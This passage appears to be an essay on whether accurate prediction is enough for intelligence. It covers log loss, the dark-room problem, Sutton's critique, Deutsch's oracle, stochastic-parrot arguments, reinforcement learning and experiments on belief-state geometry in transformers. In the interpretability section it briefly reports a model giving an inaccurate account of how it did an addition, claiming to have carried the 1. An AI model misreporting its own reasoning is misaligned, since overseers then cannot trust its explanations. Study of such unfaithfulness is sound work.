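Preferences are just as necessary in ordinary decisions. Suppose a perfect forecaster tells a cellist with a bad wrist that an operation would end her pain but she would never play again, and that without it she would play for another ten years, in pain every day. Even with these forecasts, she can decide only by asking whether she minds the pain more than she would miss the cello.

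A complete forecast would include her decision, and so would name one of the options, such as refusing the operation. But if she decides for her own reasons, the forecast is right because of her preference, which still determines the choice. If she instead has no preference and will do whatever the forecaster predicts, either "she will have the operation" or "she will refuse it" would come true if predicted. Both predictions would have a log loss of zero, so a forecaster that aims only for accuracy has no reason to make one instead of the other.

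Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Steering means bringing about particular outcomes, as the chess program Stockfish does when it forces checkmate. They argue in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, that prediction, unlike steering, has an objective standard.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about prediction depends on how we score predictions. If a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the right answer, it can gain by being overconfident. A forecaster that thinks the sky is 80 per cent likely to be blue and 20 per cent likely to be grey would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average by reporting those probabilities, but 0.8 by claiming to be certain of blue. Under log loss, it does best on average by reporting the probabilities it believes, and the losses on separate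 questions add up to the loss on the combined question. Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the logarithm has both properties.

With this standard and the same information, good predictors tend to make the same forecasts, because they are forecasting the same world. Good steerers may aim for different outcomes. Two equally skilled generals may fight for opposite sides, and someone who ends up with a pineapple pizza has steered well only if he likes pineapple. Forecasts about the cellist are an exception, because her behaviour depends on the forecast she hears. Two flawless forecasters could make opposite predictions about her, and whichever one she listened to would be right.

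Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction requires steering, and they do not think that real minds have separate modules for the two. A physicist who wants to predict how a new material will behave may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and go and get them. In their view, even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering.

This gives the sufficiency thesis some support. If predicting well enough over a broad range required skilled planning, such accuracy would be evidence of planning too. But the argument applies only to predictors that have to gather evidence or manage their own thinking. Block's table does neither, because its makers did all the work in advance. And a system that plans only to improve its forecasts has shown that it can pursue one goal, while Legg and Hutter's definition covers many.

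### Replies that put the goal elsewhere

Agüera y Arcas makes action part of prediction. In his interview with Poggio Lab, he says that the purpose of a brain is predicting different possible futures conditional on one's own actions "and picking the better future". The conditional forecasts correspond to AIXI's ξ. Judging which future is better requires a goal, which AIXI's rewards provide. Natural selection gave bacteria a preference for survival, but the harbour computer has no such preference, and improving its tide forecasts would not give it one.

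Another reply is that we can get actions from a pure predictor by asking it what would happen next in a case that ended well. Given a chess position and the fact that White went on to win, a good predictor will tend to give strong moves for White, even if it does not have the goal of winning.

However, the actions that usually precede success may not be the ones most likely to bring it about. Suppose that doctors give 90 per cent of patients an old drug that cures half of them, and give the others a new drug that cures 90 per cent. The patients are otherwise alike. Out of 100 patients, 45 recover on the old drug and 9 on the new one. A patient who recovered therefore most likely took the old drug, with a probability of 45/54, or about 83 per cent. To find the better treatment, we have to ask how likely recovery is with each drug and add a rule for choosing the drug with the higher probability,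 as AIXI does.

The question also introduces a goal, because someone has to define "ended well". A predictor that can describe games White won can also describe games White lost, so it can help someone who wants to lose to a child without the child noticing.

A defender could accept all this and claim that accurate prediction is nearly the whole of intelligence, with a goal as the small addition that turns it into action. "Checkmate the king" is only three words, whereas foreseeing how a game will go is very hard. But choosing a plan may take a lot of work even with perfect forecasts. With 30 options at each of ten steps, there are about 6 × 10^14 possible plans. A system that tried a million a second would need about 19 years to try them all, so a practical planner has to find good plans without doing so.

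Chen compares six kinds of definition of intelligence and finds that those based on prediction explain a lot and are easy to test, but do not adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and its benefits. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Under this definition, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, prediction alone is not sufficient for intelligence.

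### The dark room

A more ambitious reply is that separate goals are unnecessary. According to predictive processing, a family of theories that includes the free energy principle, brains both perceive and act to reduce surprise. "Surprise" here means log loss, which is higher for less probable observations, not the feeling. An elephant on stage at a magic show may astonish the audience even though it is not very improbable there.

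If animals act only to reduce surprise, they might be expected to find a dark, empty room and stay there, where nothing unpredictable would happen and they would starve. *The Problems with Prediction* identifies several worries in this dark-room problem, and the simplest has a standard answer. Surprise depends on what an animal's model leads it to expect, and animals do not expect darkness and hunger. Suppose a mouse's model gives a probability of 0.99 to having eaten in the past day. Its log loss is 0.01 on a day with food and 4.61 on a day without, so the mouse can reduce its surprise by leaving the room to look for food.

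But a mouse that forecast well would start to expect hunger after a week without food in the dark. Once it gave hunger a probability of 0.99, staying in the room would surprise it least. The answer works only if the mouse keeps expecting food whatever the evidence, which makes this expectation more like a thermostat's setpoint than a forecast.

Another worry is that familiar states are not always the best ones. *The Problems with Prediction* quotes critics who ask whether a wolf that suddenly finds plenty of deer should eat only its usual amount, and whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket. Supporters reply that people have deeper expectations, such as being fed and having resources, which outweigh their experience of poverty. They add that an agent unsure which state is best will try several, which would explain some exploration and play.

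These replies save the theory by adding whatever expectations the behaviour requires. Christopher Thornton objected that if we can attribute any model we like to an animal, the claim that it minimises surprise becomes true by definition. Friston answered that "the tautology here is deliberate", and compared the principle to fitness in evolutionary theory, which also describes living things without being a recipe for making them. The philosopher Colin Klein replied that tautologies do not explain why things happen.

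Some theorists consider adding drives that do not work by reducing surprise, such as a tendency to take any reward within reach. This directly explains why the mouse leaves the room, but a single principle then no longer explains all behaviour. On either account, something other than accuracy makes the mouse leave, whether we call it a desire or an expectation that resists evidence.

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens also start from predictive processing, but conclude that "prediction is not everything to adaptive behaviour". An animal's predictions also have to fit its body, surroundings and available energy. A tick, for example, waits on a plant until it smells a chemical that mammals give off, then lets go. If it misses the animal, it has to use energy climbing back up, so it matters how accurately it located the source of the smell.

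One argument is that animals are good at turning a general pattern into a detailed action in a new situation. A ballet dancer who takes up salsa can use her experience of balance and timing, and can feel how her partner is leading her. A language model might describe the steps well, but it has no physical experience of momentum or a partner's touch.

This is good evidence that learning from text can leave out knowledge needed to move a body. It is weaker evidence against the sufficiency thesis, since part of the complaint is that the model cannot accurately predict how the dancer should move. A system that could predict every shift of her weight and its consequences might have what the language model lacks, though it would still need a goal, such as performing the dance.

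### Predicting what people say

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models can predict only what a person would say. He said in a 2025 interview, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, that a world model enables a system to predict what will happen. In his view, a language model does not gain a world model by imitating people who have one.

Sutton contrasted language models with agents that learn from experience, which act, see what follows and adjust. He argued that when a language model talks to somebody, the tokens it produces are its actions and do not predict how the other person will respond. If the response is unexpected, the model does not change. He also argued that the model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another. Patel suggested that next-token prediction was itself a goal. Sutton answered that a goal has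 to involve changing the world, and that predicting tokens does not influence them.

The best reply to the first part of this objection is that what people write often depends on what happened. A laboratory report describes the method before the result, so predicting the result means predicting the outcome of an experiment. Interviews and novels contain both sides of a conversation, so during pre-training the model also predicts how people respond, and training corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton therefore overstates the contrast. But people leave many events out of what they write and misreport others, and a perfect predictor of text would repeat their mistakes.

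Sutton's case is stronger on what happens after training, since a surprising reply from a user does not change the model's parameters. Patel pointed out that a model can still change course within a conversation, for instance by noticing that its approach to a maths problem has failed and starting again. A comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that a larger system could keep learning, for example by saving notes, even if the language model inside it did not. A system that has stopped learning can also still make forecasts, though they will become less accurate as the world changes.

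Patel cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is different because its consequences can be computed, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

Sutton's own earlier account of goals makes it hard to claim that language models in general lack them. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton adopted Dennett's approach. On that account, a system has a goal if we understand it better through the outcomes it tends to bring about than through its mechanism. By this test, a model that keeps changing its approach until it finds a proof has a goal, at least for anyone watching it work.

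Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to solve such problems, so this goal may not come from prediction alone. In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel treats imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous and sees pre-training as a useful starting point for learning from results. That answers Sutton's claim that language models are the wrong place to start, but it doesn't show that prediction is enough. Sutton has since estimated that language models make up about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

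### Deutsch's oracle

A system might predict what will happen, and even have goals, without being able to explain anything. The physicist David Deutsch argues that prediction and explanation are different. In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of a book from the 1990s, he compares memorising every recorded position of the planets with memorising a formula that gives them all. The formula covers far more cases, including future ones, but he thinks knowing it gives no more understanding of why the planets move as they do. Einstein's general theory of relativity does explain this, by describing how matter curves space and time. Researchers have since trained a network on planetary orbits to test whether learning to predict them well also means learning the underlying law.

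Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are only instruments for making predictions. He imagines that a visitor from another planet gives us an oracle that can predict the result of any possible experiment but explains nothing. If instrumentalists were right, we would have no further use for scientific theories, except as entertainment.

Deutsch's oracle can predict the result of any experiment but cannot explain it. Given the design of a spaceship and the plan for a test flight, it could predict how the flight would go, but we would have to produce the design ourselves. If it predicted that the ship would explode on take-off, we would still have to understand how the ship is supposed to work in order to prevent the explosion. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments, not theories. He adds that we already have such an oracle in the physical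 world, which gives us the result of any experiment we carry out but no explanation.

He thinks that even for weather forecasts, we would be satisfied with bare predictions only if they were complete and perfect. If a forecaster expects wind tomorrow, it matters whether the cause is a nearby area of high pressure or a distant hurricane, because people should take more precautions against a hurricane.

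An instrumentalist can reply that we should ask the oracle better questions. We may correctly predict that a conjuror's cups will be empty without knowing how the balls vanished, but we could also ask what we would see if the cups were made of glass. Similarly, we could ask whether the spaceship would still explode if half of its parts were flawless. If a single faulty part among 1,000 causes the explosion, ten such questions will find it, since each one halves the number of parts it could be. We could then ask about the temperature and pressure around that part just before the explosion. With enough answers, we would know what went wrong and what would have prevented it, which is much of what we want from an explanation.

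Deutsch could answer that the person questioning the oracle is doing the explaining. She has to know that a ship has parts, suspect that one of them is faulty, and recognise what a sudden rise in pressure means. The oracle also doesn't help her choose which of countless questions to ask. The planner has the same difficulty, because even with a perfect forecast for every option, someone still has to search through them.

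Because experiments can involve people, the instrumentalist can ask a more powerful question, such as what a thousand good engineers would write in a report after spending ten years on the problem. An oracle that can predict the result of any possible experiment would have to produce that report, including a new design and an explanation of why the old one exploded. Deutsch notes that some experiments would be too complicated to describe to the oracle, and this experiment might well be one of them. But if we could describe it, perfect prediction would provide explanations.

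The explanation would then come from the engineers whose work the oracle had predicted. Someone who agrees with Block would say the oracle need not understand the explanation, while a functionalist might say that any process that can produce the report must reproduce the engineers' thinking. Either way, the oracle would not have written the report unless somebody had wanted a spaceship and thought to ask.

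## Whether a system that only predicts the next token can be intelligent

Even if accurate prediction is not enough for intelligence, a system that predicts may still be intelligent. Critics who dismiss language models because they "only predict the next token" deny this. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. A language model's task is to predict the next token.
2. Nothing whose task is prediction can reason or understand.
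3. Anything intelligent can reason or understand.
4. Therefore, a language model is not intelligent.

Critics usually go straight from the first step of the argument to the last. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect examples, including Gary Marcus's remark that language models are "little more than autocomplete on steroids". They compare the jump to arguing that because Michael Jordan is a basketball player, he is just a basketball player. The argument depends on the second step, but critics put the word "just" in its place.

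The first two steps are hard to defend together because "task" can mean different things. If it means everything that goes on inside a system, then a system whose only task is guessing from word frequencies presumably cannot reason, but the first step then needs evidence about what goes on inside language models. If it means what the system was rewarded for in training, the first step is true of any model that has only been pre-trained, but there is no obvious reason to believe the second.

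*Taming AI Bots* (2023), a technical paper, argues that successful pre-training leaves a model with a representation of the text that keeps what helps predict the next token and as little as possible of anything else, including what sentences mean. It concludes that there is "no meaning to be found" in a pre-trained model. But meaning often helps predict the next token. After "The vase fell onto the stone floor, so Maria went to fetch a", a good guess is "broom", which is easier to come up with if you realise that the vase broke. The paper's conclusion follows only if meaning is useless for prediction, which is the point in dispute.

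### Stochastic parrots

The best-known case for the second step comes from the linguist Emily Bender. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she, Gebru and colleagues warned about the trend towards ever larger models such as GPT-3. They worried about environmental damage and biased training text, and also that fluent output would mislead people. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how these tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

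Bender and Alexander Koller had explained the point about meaning a year earlier with a story about a highly intelligent octopus. It taps an undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. When one castaway faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it knows the words but has never come across sticks or bears.

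The octopus is intelligent by assumption, so the story could show at most that an intelligent creature may fail to learn what words mean. In the story, the octopus fails because it has only text to learn from, not because its task is prediction. It would do no better if it translated the messages or memorized them, but it might learn a good deal about bears if it learned to predict what a camera on the island would show next.

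According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Koller also thought that no pure language model could correctly complete the sentence "Three plus five equals", a claim that turned out to be wrong. The same post argues that the 2021 description fits Markov chains but not transformers. A transformer is technically also a Markov chain if the state is the whole text so far, but "stitching together" describes Shannon's method much better, because he picked each word from a random book based only on the word before it.

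In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post from May 2026, Bender explains that the phrase "stochastic parrot" was one attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text. She now also calls them "synthetic text extruding machines", and objects that she never said "AI is a stochastic parrot". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

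Taken literally, this claim is easy to test. Someone who guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right and has less than one chance in a trillion of getting 60, so a model that scores 60 is not guessing at random. Bender may mean that pre-training rewards likely text whether or not it is true, which makes any truth a by-product. That is correct, but a by-product can be reliable, just as a cook who follows recipes only to please her guests may also nourish them every night.

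Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that comparing a language model to a parrot is different from dismissing it because it only predicts the next token. Parrots copy sounds rather than predict them, and a system that predicts words might, in principle, use their meanings to do so.

### Shanahan's more careful view

Shanahan accepts that language models only predict the next token, but he does not conclude that they cannot be intelligent. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he asks whether a model that solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction, and replies that it is "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. He finds it remarkable that this is enough to solve some problems that were not in the training text, even if unreliably.

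Shanahan uses a made-up pattern to explain how next-token prediction could solve reasoning problems. If a prompt says that "brink, brank" leads to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" leads to "spluffy", then gives "crick, crack", the most likely continuation is "cruck". This is true even if nobody has written that series before, because people often write series in which every line follows the same pattern. A model that has learned to complete patterns in general can do the same with a reasoning problem if the prompt includes a few problems with worked solutions. Shanahan denies that models do this by cutting and pasting pieces of their training text. He credits them with "a different sort of intelligence" from any individual's, because they draw on the writing of an enormous population.

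Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is more doubtful about belief than about reasoning. He gives the example of asking someone whether a pot is full of water. A person can look inside and change her answer, but a simple chatbot cannot. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally where this kind of checking is possible. Logic does not require such checking. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can see that Gilfred is splonky without inspecting him. So a model's isolation from the world is no reason to deny that it can reason.

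Shanahan worries that a model's reasoning may be unreliable. We can trust a program that proves theorems by applying rules of logic, because its steps follow the structure of the argument. A model that imitates good arguments might produce a bad one that looks just as convincing. In 2022 he thought we could fully trust a model's arguments only if we took the model apart and found a mechanism inside that was faithful to logic.

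Many readers took Murray Shanahan to be saying in "Talking About Large Language Models" that language models are nothing but next-token predictors. In 2024 he said he had not meant this. He would now write that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it, and he regretted seeming to rule out calling the models intelligent. He distinguishes a bare language model, which turns text into probabilities and does nothing until someone builds it into a program, from the chatbots and robots that contain one. He thinks it becomes more appropriate to speak of a system's beliefs as engineers add images, web searches and a body. On this view, "it only predicts the next token" describes a component, and a system can have abilities that its components lack.

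### What shaped a system and what it does

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 that critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He argues that brains also learn by prediction, and gain knowledge of the world as a result. Knowing that tigers pounce is the best way to predict what you will see and feel when you meet one. A child learns addition partly because it helps her predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". When she later adds up a bill, she is doing arithmetic, not guessing what the teacher would say.

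A system can even act contrary to the process that shaped it. Evolution favoured brains that led to reproduction, yet a monk can use such a brain to choose celibacy.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) parody the argument that language models cannot be intelligent because they only predict the next token. By the same reasoning, they write, human beings, as products of evolution, are "just next-child producers". They call such arguments "Justaism" and trace the mistake to the assumption that a simple objective must produce a simple system.

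The parody refutes that general assumption but is less effective against the second step of the dismissal. Natural selection is not prediction, so a critic could accept that it produced thinking creatures and still hold that training by prediction never will. Alexander's comparison with learning in the brain answers this critic if the theory of predictive coding is right.

Alexander calls the comparison very close but not exact. One difference is that what we sense depends on what we do. A child can crawl behind the sofa to see what is there, but the text in pre-training is the same whatever the model does. Another is that a brain's predictions of its sensations mostly stay inside it, and other people see only the resulting movements and speech. A language model, by contrast, outputs the probabilities that pre-training scored. The comparison is therefore more accurate for how the two systems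 learn than for how they behave.

Hussain and colleagues add that the world in which humans evolved may have been richer than any collection of text, and that competition for resources may have led to goals that favour thinking. They suggest that a language model could acquire similar goals by learning to predict text. People write for reasons, such as winning an argument or selling a car, so a model that captures those reasons will predict their words better.

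These differences between brains and language models matter a great deal for the claim that language models think as people do. They matter less for the dismissal, because its second step is about every system whose task is prediction. If brains learn to reason mainly by predicting, they are a counterexample to that step, however much they differ from language models in other ways. If predictive coding is false, this counterexample fails, but critics will still have given no reason to believe the second step.

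### Number crunchers, toys and lubricants

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think it would be a mistake for critics to go further than "next-token predictor" and call a language model just a number cruncher, even though the computer running it is multiplying and adding numbers. Their reason is that developers adjusted this arithmetic to make the model good at predicting tokens. Predicting tokens is therefore its function, in the sense of what its makers designed it to do.

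But a thing's function can change when its maker adapts it to a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and it became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds to suit that use. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company does not seem to have altered the basic product for that purpose, so on this account it is still only a water displacer. A language model is like Play-Doh, because its developers then train it to answer questions and give advice. If training for prediction made it more than a number cruncher, this further training makes it more than a next-token predictor.

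The comparison shows that the old label no longer fits chatbots, but it does not show this for a model that has only been pre-trained, such as the copy of GPT-2 on Piper's laptop. That model would still be like WD-40 however people used it. Having a new function also does not show intelligence, since a leaflet in a doctor's waiting room has the function of answering questions but does not understand them.

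Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's second argument, about explanation, also applies to models that have had no further training. Suppose that one model is good at saying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot explain how to whisk an egg, while another is good at baking and hopeless at baseball. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference. If the two learned from different texts, that explains where their abilities came from, but not how the first model answers a baseball question that nobody has asked before. They explain this by the network of associations between words that the model has learned.

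They compare this with the "gene's eye view" in biology, which tries to explain evolution entirely through competition between genes. Some genes spread by copying themselves around the genome even when this disrupts the cell. To understand this, biologists have to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on individual genes.

Critics can also try to fill the gap in their argument by claiming that next-token statistics completely explain what a model does, leaving nothing for reasoning to explain. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody knows how to give such an explanation. They also accuse the critic of begging the question. If what the model does includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded that it understands, and if it excludes understanding, the critic has assumed the conclusion.

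This accusation is hasty, because a critic could describe the model's behaviour neutrally, as a record of which tokens followed which. If a few simple statistics accounted for the whole record, that would be a good reason to doubt that the model reasoned, just as finding an earpiece on a supposed mind-reader is a good reason to doubt that he reads minds. But the explanation would have to be simple as well as complete, because a full account of the voltages in a chess computer would explain every move it made without ruling out that it was looking ahead.

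### What reinforcement learning changes

In pre-training, the right answer to every guess is the token that somebody actually wrote. Reinforcement learning often has no such token. In a simple version, developers give the model a problem, such as 17 × 24, and let it write several complete answers. A program scores each answer 1 if it reaches 408 and 0 if it does not. If two of four attempts succeed, the developers adjust the parameters to make the tokens in those two more likely and the tokens in the other two less likely. One success may have added 340 and 68, and the other 240 and 168. Training reinforces both solutions, though nobody wrote either for the model to predict. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare this to natural selection, in that successful responses become more probable much as successful animals become more common.

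Pre-training and reinforcement learning can favour different models. Suppose that, at one step in a proof, nine writers out of ten make the same mistake and only one takes the right step. Pre-training favours a model that gives the right step a probability of 0.1, for an average log loss of about 0.33. A model that gave it 0.99 would predict what people write much less well, with a loss of about 4.15. But if the rest of the proof is sound, this second model will produce a correct proof 99 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, so reinforcement learning favours it.

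The model still produces its answer one token at a time, by the same procedure as before. This is why even people who use the models for advanced work still call them next-token predictors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a guide from November, defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token. That definition is accurate as a description of the output's format.

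Some people think the label remains accurate in a stronger sense. A reader who commented on Piper's article in The Argument argued that later training only shifts the model's predictions, and that almost all the information is already there after pre-training. Shanahan took a similar view in 2022, when reinforcement learning mostly meant training on people's ratings. He imagined asking a pre-trained model to complete "Boris Frump is a", where Frump is a controversial politician. The model might be equally likely to produce a compliment or an obscenity. After raters have rewarded neutral answers, it produces "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, we are now asking the model which words are likely to follow and would also please the raters.

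This works well for Boris Frump, because raters only have to steer the model towards bland phrases it already knows. It is less convincing for a difficult problem, where the model would be predicting "words that would solve the problem", and finding those words may be as hard as solving it. If that still counts as mere prediction, so does anything a mathematician writes, and calling a system a predictor doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

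Piper, by contrast, claims that almost all the intelligent behaviour of chatbots comes from what developers do after pre-training. She and her reader could both be partly right, since a model might get most of its knowledge from pre-training and learn to use it later. Hussain and colleagues noted in 2025 that most of the data and computation still went into pre-training, but that does not show that most of the intelligent behaviour comes from it. A medical student may spend years on textbooks and only months on the wards, yet learn to treat patients mainly on the wards.

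A weaker argument of Piper's is that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, which seems odd if it can only produce likely tokens. But after such a request, surprising text is likely to come next.

Shanahan also imagined training a model on ratings alone. At first the raters would see random tokens, but they would reward the occasional "he said" or "the cat", and after an absurdly long time the model might be as capable as one trained on text. He concluded that the finished model matters more than the process that produced it. If so, whether a model learned by prediction or also from rewards does not settle whether it is intelligent.

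### Mathematical proofs from token predictors

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and that mathematicians using AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

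These results undermine the dismissal whether or not critics count Claude as a next-token predictor. If its later training means its task is no longer prediction, the first step is false. If it is still a next-token predictor because it emits one token at a time, then a next-token predictor has done much of the work on a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, and the second step could be true only if such work involves no reasoning or understanding.

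Alpöge chose the general approach to the proof, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude then made technical advances that relied on mathematics he had not fully mastered. It also reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof. If nobody has followed the reasoning from beginning to end, a person cannot have done all of it, so a critic cannot give Alpöge all the credit, as Block gave programmers the credit for his machine's jokes.

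The checking software cannot explain how the proof was found either. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean rejects invalid steps, but it does not find the route to a proof. Guessing blindly and relying on Lean to catch the errors would lead to the exponential explosion of search that Newell and Simon described. Lean addresses Shanahan's worry about trust, because mathematicians can rely on an argument it has checked without knowing what went on inside the model that produced it.

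The octopus thought experiment gives critics little support in the case of mathematics. It relies on the octopus never having encountered a bear, and nobody encounters prime numbers in that way. People learn about primes from definitions, examples and proofs, all of which can be written down.

### What sceptics can still say

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so refuting the dismissal does not show that language models are intelligent. Hussain and colleagues say they do not argue that the models are. Gilestro attacks the dismissal in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) but also accepts that the evidence does not prove that language models are intelligent. Most of his claims are about chatbots and systems with tools and memory, and he claims very little for models that have only been pre-trained.

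Success in mathematics also doesn't show how well a system can do other things. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be a serious limitation under the goal-based definition, which requires success in a wide range of environments.

Gilestro takes several objections seriously, including that a model's words may have no connection to perception and action, that a pre-trained model has no goals of its own, and that tests may reward fluency more than intelligence. Each objection is about something a system might lack, so evidence can count for or against it. None applies to a system just because it predicts. For example, the first might not apply to a robot that learned by predicting what its camera would show, but it might apply to a chatbot that learned only from rewards for its text.

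Gilestro is harder on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that language models are not intelligent, however well they perform, because intelligence requires dealing with meanings and the models work only on the form of a text. Gilestro objects that no observation could count against this conclusion, because Floridi never says what would show that a model was dealing with meanings. The argument is valid, but Floridi gives no independent way to test his premise that the models work only on form.

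Gilestro therefore asks sceptics to name a result that would change their minds. Researchers must be able to test for it, it must count equally as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and sceptics must commit to it in advance. A sceptic might, for example, require a model to learn an invented board game from one page of rules and then beat people who had read the same page.

He also imagines someone recovering one of today's language models from an alien probe, with no record of how it was made. He expects many people would be more willing to call it intelligent than they are now. He acknowledges that this difference may be reasonable, because how a system was made is evidence about what it does. Chatting like a human is less impressive if we know the model has read millions of human conversations. But this explanation does not work for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody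 had published a proof for Claude to copy.

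## What experiments on trained predictors show

Very different procedures can all be called next-token prediction, so finding out how a predictor works takes experiments on the trained model. Three systems might all continue "36+59=" with "95". One could have stored the answer, another could carry the 1 as children learn to do at school, and the third could use some other method.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced two calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, runs in parallel when it adds 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1 instead.

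In experiments like this, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from text to probabilities. They can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that estimates some quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers also alter the activations and check whether the output changes as they expected.

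### Tracking a hidden process

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested a precise version of Sutskever's claim that predicting text well requires understanding whatever produced it. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, processes that move between states that can't be observed directly and emit a symbol with each move.

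One simple process repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or a 1 at random. It has three states: about to emit 0, about to emit 1, and about to emit a random digit. An observer who knows the pattern but not the present state starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 0. The observer multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that it would emit a 0:

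- about to emit 0: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- about to emit 1: 1/3 × 0 = 0
- about to emit a random digit: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

These add up to 1/2, so dividing by 1/2 makes them probabilities again, 2/3, 0 and 1/3. The process has also moved on by one state. The observer should now believe, with probability 2/3, that it is about to emit 1 and, with probability 1/3, that it is about to emit 0. In general, if η is the row of probabilities before the symbol x appears, the new row is

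η′ = η T(x) / (the sum of the entries of η T(x))

where T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the process, starting in each state, emits x and moves to each other state.

These beliefs contain information about more than the next digit. If the series begins 0, 1, the next digit must be the random one. If it begins 1, 0, the process is equally likely to be at the step that emits 0 or the step that emits 1. The next digit therefore has a 1/2 chance of being 0 in both cases. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 after 0, 1, and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 after 1, 0.

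For their main test, Shai and colleagues used a different three-state process, which emits the letters A, B and C. The possible beliefs about the process's current state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear probe on the trained network's last layer recovered this fractal, even for data not used to fit the probe. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which text, the probe's output collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

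This process cannot show whether a network tracks anything beyond the next token, because its beliefs and its next-token probabilities carry the same information. Another process, which emits two random digits followed by a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, can show this because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same probabilities for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs fitted the distances between the beliefs themselves with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but fitted the distances between next-digit probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The researchers had to combine activations from every layer to find this, since the last layer alone did not preserve the differences. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains mathematically why such an arrangement is useful: texts that lead to nearby beliefs also lead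 to similar predictions about the whole future.

Each of these networks was trained only on the output of one process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary open language models, giving them 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F Q", from each of 40 hidden processes. The researchers designed 30 of the processes for the study, so these were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. At the best layer, probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing that part of the activations with an unrelated belief made predictions much worse, while the other interventions left them about as good as before.

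Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well. Even then, one of the larger models typically predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last four or so letters. The researchers suggest that the activations contain useful information that does not reach the output.

Natural language is harder to test because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) warns that success with artificial processes does not show that transformers track beliefs in ordinary language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pre-trained language model for similar structures and found only one group of features supported by evidence from both prediction and intervention. So there is good evidence that transformers can infer and use a hidden state, but little so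 far that they do so with ordinary prose.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

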